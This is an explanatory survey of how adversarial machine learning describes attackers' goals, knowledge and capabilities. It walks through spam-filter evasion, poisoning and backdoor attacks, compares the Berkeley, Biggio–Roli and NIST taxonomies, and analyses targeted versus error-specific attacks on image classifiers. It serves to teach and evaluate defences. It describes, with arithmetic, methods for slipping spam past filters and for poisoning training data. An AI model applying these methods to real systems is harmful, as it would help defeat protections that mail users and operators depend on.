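# Attacker goals, knowledge and capabilities in adversarial machine learning: the taxonomies and how well they fit real attackers

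## What is a threat model, and why does a machine-learning system need one?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A threat model is a written statement of the goal, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker assumed in a security claim. A claim that a malware scanner or a face-recognition gate withstands attack applies only to some attackers, and without a threat model nobody can tell which ones.

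Spam filters are a good example for learning the vocabulary of threat models, since most people know what spammers want. The field also started with them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, dates the founding work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes of wording could get spam past a simple learned filter.

### How a spam filter learns

To build a spam filter, an email provider collects messages that people have marked as spam or as legitimate mail ("ham"). During training, a program uses these labelled examples to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the filter classifies a message. During deployment, the parameters stay fixed and the filter classifies new mail. Because spam keeps changing, operators usually retrain the filter periodically on recent messages, so an email sent today may be training data next week.

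The simplest learned filter has one parameter, a weight, for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, adds a constant, and converts the total score s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose "prize" has weight 3, "claim" 2, "regards" −1, "invoice" −1.5 and "meeting" −2, and the constant is −1. A message containing "claim" and "prize" scores 4, which gives p = 0.98. If the filter blocks every message with p above 0.5, it blocks every message with a score above zero. Messages that score exactly zero form the decision boundary between blocked and allowed messages.

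The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. For a spam message, a common choice is −log p, which is about 0.02 here because the filter is correct and nearly certain. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, that because this is an average, a model can be highly accurate overall and still badly wrong on kinds of input that rarely turn up. An attacker can deliberately search for those inputs.

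The gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input most raises the loss, helps with the search. In the toy filter, the gradient for each word is −(1 − p) times the word's weight, so the best words to add to a spam message are those with the most negative weights, and the best to remove are those with the most positive. Adding "meeting", "invoice" and "regards" lowers the score from 4 to −0.5 and brings p down to 0.38, so the filter delivers the message. In a neural network the direction differs between messages, so the attacker has to recompute it for each one. Words can only be added or removed whole, so for text the gradient only suggests which words to try.

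### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The example above is one, and spammers used the method before academics named it. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* describes the good word attack, in which the spammer inserts or appends words typical of legitimate email. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers responded to better filters by misspelling the incriminating words, then from 2005 by putting the whole message inside an attached image. When filter designers began to extract text from images, the spammers covered the images with random noise.

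A poisoning attack changes the data, labels or updates from which a model learns. SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter in the 2000s, shows how little tampering this can take. Its basic score for a word is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Take 5,000 messages of each kind and a supplier's name that occurs in ten legitimate messages and in no spam. The name scores 0. Somebody now sends 100 junk messages containing the name, the operator quite correctly marks them as spam, and after retraining the name scores 0.91. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, which changes these figures only slightly.)

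*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a "dictionary attack" based on this arithmetic. The attack filled junk messages with 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When such messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The paper notes that the attack messages were enormous. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail together, so an operator who looked at message length would have noticed something unusual.

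A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) used a quotation at the foot of the email as the trigger, since many people sign off with one. They added it to a tenth of the spam in the training set, relabelled those messages as legitimate, and trained a neural network on the result. The filter was about 97.9% accurate on ordinary mail, slightly better than a cleanly trained one, so a customer testing it would have noticed nothing wrong. With the trigger attached, 99.4% to 100% of spam got through, depending on the quotation. The quotations themselves caused some of this, because cleanly trained filters also let through 12% and 25% of the same messages. The test set had only about 157 spam emails, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

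### Measuring an attack

A spammer who can rewrite a message completely can always get it delivered, for example by replacing it with an ordinary note about a meeting. Evasion is therefore a meaningful problem only if something limits the rewriting. Researchers call this limit a perturbation budget. For images it is usually a distance between the original and altered pixel values, and for email it can be the number or share of words changed. The attacker then looks for the altered message within the budget that gives the filter the highest loss. Any such budget is a stand-in for what the spammer cares about, that the message still sells something.

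*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) shows how much damage an attacker can do by altering a small share of words. The researchers trained six neural-network filters and altered the test messages, choosing words by how strongly a filter associated them with spam. One filter was 98.56% accurate on untouched mail. When the researchers selected 3% of the words in the collection for attack, its accuracy fell to 65.35% if they deleted those words and to 55.38% if they replaced them with a token the model did not recognise. About half of the test messages were spam, so a filter that gave every message the same verdict would have scored around 50%. In a separate test on another filter, accuracy kept falling as the researchers deleted a larger share of words.

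Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is met. The two can differ widely for the same attack. For example, a spam filter might correctly classify 490 of 500 spam messages and 490 of 500 legitimate ones. If a spammer then alters the 490 spam messages that the filter caught and half of them get through, the attack success rate is 50%. Robust accuracy is 73.5%, because it also counts the legitimate messages, which the spammer did not alter. To interpret either number alone, a reader needs to know which messages the attacker could alter.

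Both numbers also depend on the budget. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one that is more accurate on clean data becomes less accurate than the other once the attack is strong enough, so a designer who expects attackers might prefer the other.

### Three attackers of one filter

Bulk spammers want advertisements to reach inboxes, no matter whose. They know roughly which words appear in ordinary email but little or nothing about the filter's parameters, and they can change only their own messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the known attacks by real spammers on working filters and found that the spammers usually disguised suspicious content or added harmless content. Security researchers call the result an integrity violation, meaning that the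 system errs to the attacker's benefit.

A competitor might instead want to stop a firm from receiving particular messages. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants rival bids to land in the customer's spam folder, and Huang and colleagues imagine a business owner who wants to stop customers' orders from reaching a rival. This is an availability violation because the filter becomes useless to a legitimate user, at least for that mail. The competitor knows things that the spammer doesn't, such as the names of the bidders, their products and their staff, and perhaps the template that bids follow. The competitor sends the victim junk mail containing those words and waits for the filter to train on it.

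Nelson and colleagues tested this "focused attack" on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, with 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, and guessing more of the words raised that share. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

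Another possible attacker is an insider who works for the provider, or for a contractor that prepares its data, and can edit the training set. Nelson and colleagues deliberately restricted their attacker, who could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always learned from attack messages as spam. An insider has neither restriction and can relabel spam as legitimate, which is how Roychoudhury and Veldanda planted their backdoor. The attacker in that experiment had even more power, since it supplied the customer with a finished model. To profit from a backdoor, an insider also needs someone to send mail that carries the trigger. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control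 over both the training data and the inputs at deployment.

### Why "this filter is secure" is an unfinished sentence

Suppose the operator now installs Reject On Negative Impact, a defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed. It trains small versions of the filter with and without each incoming message, and discards the message if including it causes many more mistakes on a sample of existing mail. In a preliminary test it caught every dictionary-attack email and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it could not pick out the focused-attack emails. A dictionary attack damages the classification of all sorts of mail, so its effect shows up in the sample. A focused attack's target is a single message that has not arrived yet and so is not in the sample.

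Whether the filter is secure depends on the attacker. The evidence that it can withstand someone who poisons it with a dictionary is encouraging but limited. It is not secure against the competitor. The defence does not affect a bulk spammer who adds good words, because that spammer does not need to touch the training data. The experiment did not test a backdoor, but the explanation for the defence's failure against the competitor applies there too, since a sample of ordinary mail contains no triggers.

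The attacker's goal matters as much as the means of attack. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that adjusts the filter's thresholds to suit the data. Under the dictionary attack, the defended filter never sent legitimate mail to the spam folder, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the mailbox. The defence therefore held up well if the attacker's goal was to make users lose legitimate mail, but failed if the goal was to stop the filter separating spam from other mail.

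Papernot and colleagues state that a system's security is measured against the attacker goals and capabilities its designers meant it to resist. The claim "this filter is secure" can't be judged true or false without specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, just as "this shelf is strong enough" can't be judged without knowing the load.

A defence that stops one attacker also stops a second if both want the same thing and the first knows and can do everything the second can. An insider who can insert messages into the training set can do anything the competitor does by sending mail, so if the insider cannot make the filter block the rival's bids, neither can the competitor. Showing that the insider cannot plant a backdoor would not establish this, because the goal is different. The condition also fails for the bulk spammer and the competitor, because the spammer alters incoming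 mail and the competitor alters what the filter learns.

### Two questions about the research

Even a complete threat model can mislead if the experiment tests a different attacker from the one described, and this happens in ordinary papers. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe attackers who can only modify test messages and have no access to the filter. But their experiments choose words using a filter's numerical spam scores, and one of their methods uses attention weights, values inside a neural network that indicate how much each word counted. An outside sender would not normally have either. The experiments also altered both spam and legitimate emails, though a spammer cannot edit other people's mail. The drop in accuracy is real, but it is hard to say how much of it an outsider could cause.

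The other possibility is that the experiment matches the threat model but few real attackers do. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real spammers mostly practised evasion, and say they chose to work on poisoning because they found it "more compelling". That is a good reason to study poisoning, and studying it may even be the right way to get ahead of attackers, but the resulting papers are a poor guide to what the operator of a spam filter will face next month.

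Both problems extend well beyond spam, and they raise two questions about all research on attacks against machine learning. Did papers evaluate the attackers they described, and do those attackers resemble the ones real systems face?

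## How did the taxonomies develop, and where do they differ?

Researchers built up the vocabulary for describing attackers over about twenty years, starting with an attacker who has to make a profit. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter each have costs and rewards.

### A spammer with a price list

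In this game the spammer can alter spam but not other people's legitimate mail. Every change has a price, and every spam message that gets through earns a reward. The spammer's expected profit is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [R(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The sum runs over all messages x and their true classes y (spam or legitimate), and P(x, y) is how often each combination occurs. A(x) is the message after the spammer has altered it, C(A(x)) is the class the filter assigns to it, R is the spammer's reward for that result, and W is the total cost of the changes. The filter's formula is similar, with gains for correct classifications, losses for wrong ones, and a cost for each feature measured. Measuring words costs almost nothing, but Dalvi and colleagues were also considering counter-terrorism, where one measurement can require a large staff and expensive equipment.

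The spammer's best move is to find the cheapest changes that reverse the filter's decision, and to make them only if they cost less than the reward. In the toy filter above, a message with "claim" and "prize" scores 4, and the spammer has to add "meeting", "invoice" and "regards" to bring the score below zero. If each added word costs 1, the changes cost 3, so they are worth making for a spammer who earns 20 from a delivered message but not for one who earns 2.

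Dalvi and colleagues simulated such a spammer on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The reward was 20 and each added word cost 1. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the spammer altered them and all 481 afterwards. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other missed 164.

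These results assume that both sides know each other's prices and rewards, and that the spammer knows the filter's model. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. The results also assume that the spammer plays optimally. The anticipating filter treats a blatant spam message as legitimate if a few words could easily have disguised it, because an optimal spammer would have disguised it. This helps the filter avoid blocking real mail, but it also lets through a lazy spammer's messages that the ordinary filter would have caught.

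When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game over many rounds, the filter's score kept alternating between two values. The spammer added innocent-looking words, the retrained filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammer switched to others. The abandoned words then began to look innocent again.

### Three axes and eight classes

To use this game, a defender needs figures for the attacker's prices, and few defenders have them. A group at Berkeley sorted attacks into kinds instead. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), proposed a first taxonomy, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, extended it. It has three axes:

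- Influence: a causative attack changes what the model learns through control over training data, and an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the model's existing mistakes. Most researchers now say "poisoning" and "evasion", although "exploratory" also covers an attacker who merely probes the model for information.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, and an availability attack gets harmless inputs refused.
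- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack succeeds if any of a broad class of inputs goes wrong. Barreno and colleagues describe this as a spectrum.

Because the axes are independent, two choices on each give eight classes. These are the examples that Barreno and colleagues offer for a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
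| Causative, targeted | Teach the filter to accept one planned spam message | Teach the filter to block one expected legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Teach the filter to accept any one of many versions of a spam campaign | Teach the filter to block much of the legitimate mail |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one person's inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try many campaigns and see which gets through | Flood any of several inboxes |

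Barreno and colleagues illustrate the top left cell with a spammer who wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur can't tell the two apart, so if it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the sales pitch. The spammer has to make sure the filter retrains before the campaign starts.

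The exploratory availability cells fit less well. In the example, the attacker sends a large amount of spam with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounce messages and angry replies, but the filter could be working perfectly. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this class on the learning component are uncommon, and suspect that attackers have easier ways to deny service without touching the training data. They do suggest that an attacker could send many emails with images so that a filter's slow image analysis delays the mail. Biggio and Roli left the corresponding cell of their table blank. In Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cell contains "energy-latency" attacks, which increase the computing time or energy that a neural network needs. These are similar to the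 image attack suggested in 2010.

### Privacy, and the order of moves

Barreno and colleagues left privacy for future research, noting that a spam filter's treatment of certain keywords might reveal what its users' mail is about. In 2011, Huang and colleagues made privacy a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to infer confidential information from the learning process. They also widened availability violations to include both false positives and false negatives, provided there are enough errors to make the system unusable.

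Barreno and colleagues had also written the contest as two games, one for exploratory and one for causative attacks. Huang and colleagues merged these into a single sequence:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for tampering with the training data, A(train), and another for tampering with the data that the model meets afterwards, A(eval). The attacker may know H.
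3. The defender collects the training data, including whatever A(train) has done to it, and H produces a classifier f.
4. The classifier predicts labels for new data, including whatever A(eval) has done to it, and the result depends on how often its prediction f(x) differs from the true label y.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make, since an exploratory attacker has no A(train). The other two axes determine which mistakes in step 4 the attacker cares about. The games also differ in the order of moves. Dalvi and colleagues' filter responds to a spammer who has planned against an older filter, while in the Berkeley game the attacker can respond to the classifier the defender has actually trained. Barreno and colleagues noted this difference, which makes their game harder for the defender.

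Huang and colleagues' sequence describes a single round of training, but real systems retrain. In their own example, an attacker exploited the retraining of a network monitor trained to recognize normal traffic. The attacker added junk traffic along the route it later meant to flood, so that the monitor learned to treat large swings there as normal. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the monitor missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took many weeks to have the same effect, but was less conspicuous.

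### Two attacks that differ on one axis

Nelson and colleagues introduced the dictionary attack and the focused attack on the SpamBayes filter. Both are causative availability attacks, but they differ in specificity because the dictionary attack targets legitimate mail in general and the focused attack targets one email.

To test the dictionary attack, the Berkeley researchers used a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and plotted the share of legitimate mail that the filter misclassified against the share of the training set that the attacker controlled, up to 10%. Among the several dictionaries they compared, an ideal one containing every possible word soon made the filter classify all legitimate mail as spam. The Usenet words did more damage than a spelling checker's word list, because email is full of slang and misspellings that a spelling checker leaves out.

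Barreno and colleagues later gave exact figures for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which the attacker controlled 1%, or about ten. Without an attack, the filter correctly passed 97% of legitimate mail. This fell to 66% with the spelling checker's list, 47% with the Usenet list, and 4.6% with the ideal attack. The filter marked the rest as spam or "unsure".

A test of the focused attack used 200 target emails, an inbox of 5,000 messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word. The attack's effect on the target was comparable to the Usenet attack's effect on mail in general. In the smaller inboxes, again with 1% contamination, 78% of the targets still got through when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, 30% when it guessed three tenths, about 6% when it guessed half, and none when it guessed nine tenths.

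Dictionary and focused attacks break the same property by the same means, but the Reject On Negative Impact defence worked much better against dictionary attacks. In a later and fuller test, it again rejected every dictionary message, and the filter went back to passing 95% of legitimate mail. It rejected only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, about four in five targets failed to arrive as normal mail. A defender who asked only whether the filter resisted "causative availability attacks" would therefore have got a misleading answer, which is a good argument for the specificity axis. The defence also threw away about 3% of ordinary messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower.

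These experiments also show that the attacker's knowledge matters, though it is not one of the three axes. The focused attack went from mostly failing to always succeeding as the attacker's guesses improved, and the success of the dictionary attack depended on how closely the attacker's word list matched the victim's mail. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, saying that they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate it.

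### Knowledge as a variable

Biggio and Roli, building on the Berkeley taxonomy, describe an attacker by its goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal includes the Berkeley scheme's three violations and its specificity. They add error specificity, which is whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or will accept any. Barreno and colleagues did not need this distinction because they considered only two classes, so a filter that misclassifies spam can only call it legitimate. The distinction matters when there are more classes, as in Biggio and Roli's example of a humanoid robot that recognises 28 kinds of object. They caused its vision system to classify a laundry detergent as a cup.

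They write the attacker's knowledge as a list with four entries:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data. X is the set of features, the properties of an input that the model uses, such as the list of words in the toy spam filter. f is the learning algorithm, including the quantity it minimises during training, and w is the set of parameters learned in training, such as the weight of 3 for "prize". A hat marks an entry that the attacker can only estimate. An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect similar data and train a stand-in model has θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). An outsider who can only send queries still has estimates of all four, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), because anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it was trained on spam.

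Capability has two parts, which are the attacker's influence over training and test data and the limits on how the attacker can change that data. A malware author, for example, can often add instructions that never run but can't remove the ones that do the damage. The strategy then combines all of this in one optimisation problem:

D_c* = argmax A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

D_c is the set of examples that the attacker starts with. Φ(D_c) contains every altered version of that set that the attacker's capability allows, and D_c′ is one such version. A(D_c′, θ) measures how well the altered set achieves the attacker's goal, calculated from θ, the attacker's knowledge. "Argmax" means the version that makes this measure largest, which is labeled D_c*. If some entries in θ are estimates, the best attack on the attacker's stand-in model may work less well against the real one.

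An evasion attack handles one input x at a time. If any wrong answer will do, the problem becomes

maximise Ω(x′) = max f_l(x′) − f_k(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

Here x′ is the altered input, f_k(x′) is the model's confidence in the true class k, and max f_l(x′) is its highest confidence in any other class. Ω is positive when the model misclassifies the input. The distance d between the original and the altered input can't exceed the perturbation budget d_max, and x_lb and x_ub are the lowest and highest values allowed for each feature. A spammer who can only add words would set x_lb equal to the original message, so that no word count can go down. For a poisoning attack, D_c contains training examples instead, and in an availability attack A measures the errors of the model trained on them.

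The attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' game looks for the cheapest change that works, while Biggio and Roli's looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Suppose the toy filter also gives the word "thanks" a weight of −1, and the spammer may add up to four words. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer stops after adding three, when the score is −0.5 and the filter still gives the message a 38% probability of being spam. Biggio and Roli's spammer adds all four, which lowers the score to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. Biggio and Roli recommend testing security with this stronger attacker, because minimal changes show how sensitive a model is, not how well it withstands someone trying hard. But a fixed limit treats every change within it as free and every change beyond it as impossible, so the model no longer accounts for the spammer's profit.

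The term "causative" changed meaning as the taxonomies developed. Huang and colleagues noted that some causative attackers control only the training data, such as their own SpamBayes attacker, who can't edit the legitimate mail they want blocked. Biggio and Roli later defined a causative attacker as one who can manipulate both training and test data, which, read literally, excludes the SpamBayes attacker.

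### NIST's scheme for predictive AI

Vassilev and colleagues set out to unify the existing classifications into standard terminology for a field that, by their count, had produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021. Their report has separate schemes for predictive AI, such as spam filters and image classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots. It classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge, with knowledge graded from white-box to black-box.

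Attacks happen during training or deployment, and their objectives are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Poisoning happens during training and can involve the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Evasion and privacy attacks happen during deployment, as do some availability attacks, so the stage does not determine the objective. Privacy compromise covers information about the model as well as its training data, so copying a company's model through queries counts as a privacy attack even if no person's data leaks.

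NIST's six capabilities are much finer than the Berkeley division between causative and exploratory:

- training data control, meaning that the attacker can insert or change some of the training examples;
- model control, meaning that the attacker can change the parameters, for instance by sending malicious updates when many participants train a model jointly;
- testing data control, meaning that the attacker can alter the inputs to the deployed model;
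- label limit, meaning that the attacker can't choose the labels of the training examples it supplies;
- source code control, meaning that the attacker can modify the learning program or the libraries it uses;
- query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and see the model's predictions.

Label limit is a restriction on the attacker, unlike the other five items on this list, which are powers. It is included to separate ordinary poisoning from "clean-label" poisoning, in which someone else labels the attacker's examples correctly.

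Vassilev and colleagues connect each attack to an objective and to the capabilities it requires, so an operator can look up which attacks are possible with a given level of access. If outsiders can only send queries, these are black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, and many kinds of privacy attack. The Berkeley classes don't support this lookup, because "exploratory" covers both attackers who see the model's answers and attackers who never do.

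An attack can also change class under the new definitions. Barreno and colleagues classify the focused attack as an availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail. In NIST's scheme, an availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system, and poisoning that aims at a few chosen examples is an integrity violation. The focused attack fits the second description better. Anyone counting "availability attacks" across papers from different years should therefore check which definition each paper used.

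Specificity remains only in the names of attacks, such as "targeted poisoning". The index of attacks does not fit the three objectives exactly. It lists supply-chain attacks under a fourth heading, although a supply chain is a route into a system, not an objective. Model poisoning has three separate identifiers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain. Clean-label poisoning has a single identifier that appears under two headings.

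NIST says it intends to update the report as the field develops. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)*, the first edition appeared on 4 January 2024 and the current one on 24 March 2025. NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists a corrected file of 1 April 2025, with updated author affiliations and figure descriptions. It also has a note of 3 June 2025 about an error in the index of attacks on page x, to be corrected in a future revision. The page shows no later edition, and an entry added to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies in May 2026 also gives the March 2025 edition. NIST has therefore not revised its classification of predictive AI for about a year and a half.

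### Costs, attempts and the rest of the system

| Scheme | Goal | Knowledge | What the attacker can change | Attacker's costs | Number of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Profit from delivered spam | Everything, by assumption | Its own messages at deployment | A price for every change | One move each, with a repeated version |
| Barreno and colleagues | Integrity or availability, targeted or indiscriminate | An assumption, not an axis | Training data, or only later inputs | The defender's losses in reverse | Querying and repeated games, but no axis |
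| Huang and colleagues | The same, plus privacy | Discussed alongside the axes | The same | No axis | No axis |
| Biggio and Roli | Three violations, two kinds of specificity | Four components, known or estimated | Training and test data, within limits | A limit on changes instead of a price | Feedback from queries, but no number |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Three objectives | White-, grey- or black-box | Six capabilities | None | Query access, but no number |

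The oldest taxonomy, by Barreno and colleagues, covers money in the most detail. It assigns a cost to every outcome, but for simplicity it assumes that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This assumption fits spam poorly, because a message can waste the reader's time and still earn the spammer nothing. The assumption also leaves out the effort of the attack. Barreno and colleagues mention in passing that heavily disguised spam sells less, an effect that Dalvi and colleagues had already built into their formula.

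None of these schemes includes the number of attempts as a dimension, although Lowd and Meek were already measuring attacks by the number of queries in 2005. An attacker who gets ten tries and one who gets ten million both have "query access" in NIST's terms. Barreno and colleagues came close to raising this issue when they observed that a spammer who experiments with many campaigns has to avoid standing out by volume.

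The taxonomies also mostly leave out the system around the model. Vassilev and colleagues exclude attacks on the platform that hosts a model, leaving them to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An employee who adds a spammer's address to the mail server's list of trusted senders completely defeats the spam filter without touching its data, parameters or learning code. The surrounding system can also help the defender. Barreno and colleagues note that mail operators suppress bounce messages and block remote images because a spammer can use both to learn which messages got through. These measures leave the model unchanged but limit how much the attacker can learn about it.

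## What does the attacker want, and which goals did papers measure?

Researchers use "targeted attack" for both an attack that has to succeed on a particular input and one that has to produce a particular wrong answer. An attacker can need either without the other. The standard tests of image classifiers assume an attacker who gets a random image and will accept any wrong answer, which doesn't describe a fraudster or a malware author well.

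### Two meanings of "targeted"

Barreno and colleagues' specificity axis applies "targeted" to inputs. According to Biggio and Roli, Papernot and colleagues instead used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors in another 2016 paper, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Biggio and Roli kept the older meaning because it was already in use, with "error specificity" as a separate term. The newer meaning caught on anyway, at least in work on images. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, calls an attack targeted if the attacker wants a specific incorrect output and untargeted if any error will do.

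Combining the two distinctions gives four attackers:

| | One chosen wrong answer (error-specific) | Any wrong answer (error-generic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular input (targeted) | An intruder whose face has to pass as the finance director's | A fugitive whose face must not match his own police record |
| Any of many inputs (indiscriminate) | A seller who needs a shopping site to file any one of fifty listings for fake medicine under "vitamins" | A prankster who wants a screenshot of any absurd mistake |

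With only two classes, as in a spam filter, there is only one wrong answer, so the two columns are the same. *Security Matters* (2018), another survey, notes that the attacker's choice of wrong answer matters more in image classification, where there may be thousands of classes.

Other surveys mix the meanings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review of attacks on systems that interpret signals from the body, treats "non-targeted" and "indiscriminate" as synonyms. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) first follows Barreno and colleagues, then defines a targeted attack as one against a specific learning algorithm or architecture. Depending on the paper, a success rate for "indiscriminate" attacks might therefore refer to attacks on any input, attacks that cause any error or attacks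 on any machine-learning system.

### Raising one loss or lowering another

Both kinds of error can be written in terms of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is about a label. An error-generic attacker raises the loss on the true label y:

maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the original input, x′ the altered one, d the distance between them, and ε the perturbation budget. An error-specific attacker picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss on that label:

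minimise L(f(x′), t), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Suppose a classifier of three road signs is given a picture of a stop sign and scores "stop" at 5, "give way" at 4 and "speed limit" at 0. The usual way to convert scores to probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total, which gives 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Real budgets limit how much the attacker can change the pixels, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the budget lets the attacker move each score by at most 1 in either direction.

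The error-generic attacker lowers the score for "stop" to 4 and raises "give way" to 5 and "speed limit" to 1. The loss on "stop" rises from 0.32 to 1.33, and the classifier outputs "give way". An error-specific attacker who needs the output "speed limit" raises that score to 1 and lowers "stop" to 4 and "give way" to 3. The loss on "speed limit" falls from 5.32 to 3.35, but the classifier still outputs "stop", so the attack fails.

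The error-generic goal is never harder, because any altered image that the classifier reads as a speed limit is also an image that it doesn't read as a stop sign. With the same input, knowledge and budget, every success for the error-specific attacker would also satisfy the error-generic one. The smallest change that produces any wrong answer equals the smallest change needed for the easiest wrong answer:

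d_generic(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_specific(x, t)

An attack algorithm may fail to find an alteration that exists. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that many error-generic attacks lower the model's confidence in the right answer, while error-specific attacks raise its confidence in another answer. These searches take different paths, so trying an error-specific attack for each wrong answer in turn sometimes succeeds where an error-generic attack fails. They advise researchers to run both kinds and to state which one they used.

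Many real goals fall between causing one specific error and causing any error. An intruder might be content to pass as any of the 200 employees who can open a door. The intruder then needs only the smallest change that makes the system accept them as one of those employees. Adding an acceptable answer can make the goal easier but never harder. The error-generic goal also has stricter versions. *Security Matters* describes attackers who try to push the correct label out of the model's top few guesses, or to fool a classifier on natural images in general with a single small perturbation. Using a single perturbation is harder than altering each image separately, because the same change has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

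### Easy and hard wrong answers

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how much harder it is to get a chosen wrong answer than just any wrong answer, using three ways of choosing the target class. In the average case, they picked a wrong class at random. For the other two, they attacked towards every wrong class and reported the easiest as the best case for the attacker and the hardest as the worst case.

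They attacked undefended networks, with full knowledge of their parameters, on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes) and ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes). To save time on ImageNet, they found the easiest and hardest among 100 randomly sampled classes. The table gives the average change needed, either as the number of pixels altered or as the Euclidean distance between the images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

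| Images and measure | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, pixels altered | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels altered | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, pixels altered | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| ImageNet, Euclidean distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

With ten classes, forcing the hardest wrong answer took roughly two to four times as much change as forcing the easiest. On ImageNet, it took about seven times the distance and over a hundred times as many pixels, although those 5,200 pixels were only about 6% of the picture. The CIFAR-10 gap is probably a little exaggerated, because that network was only 80% accurate and an image it already got wrong needed no change for the easiest answer.

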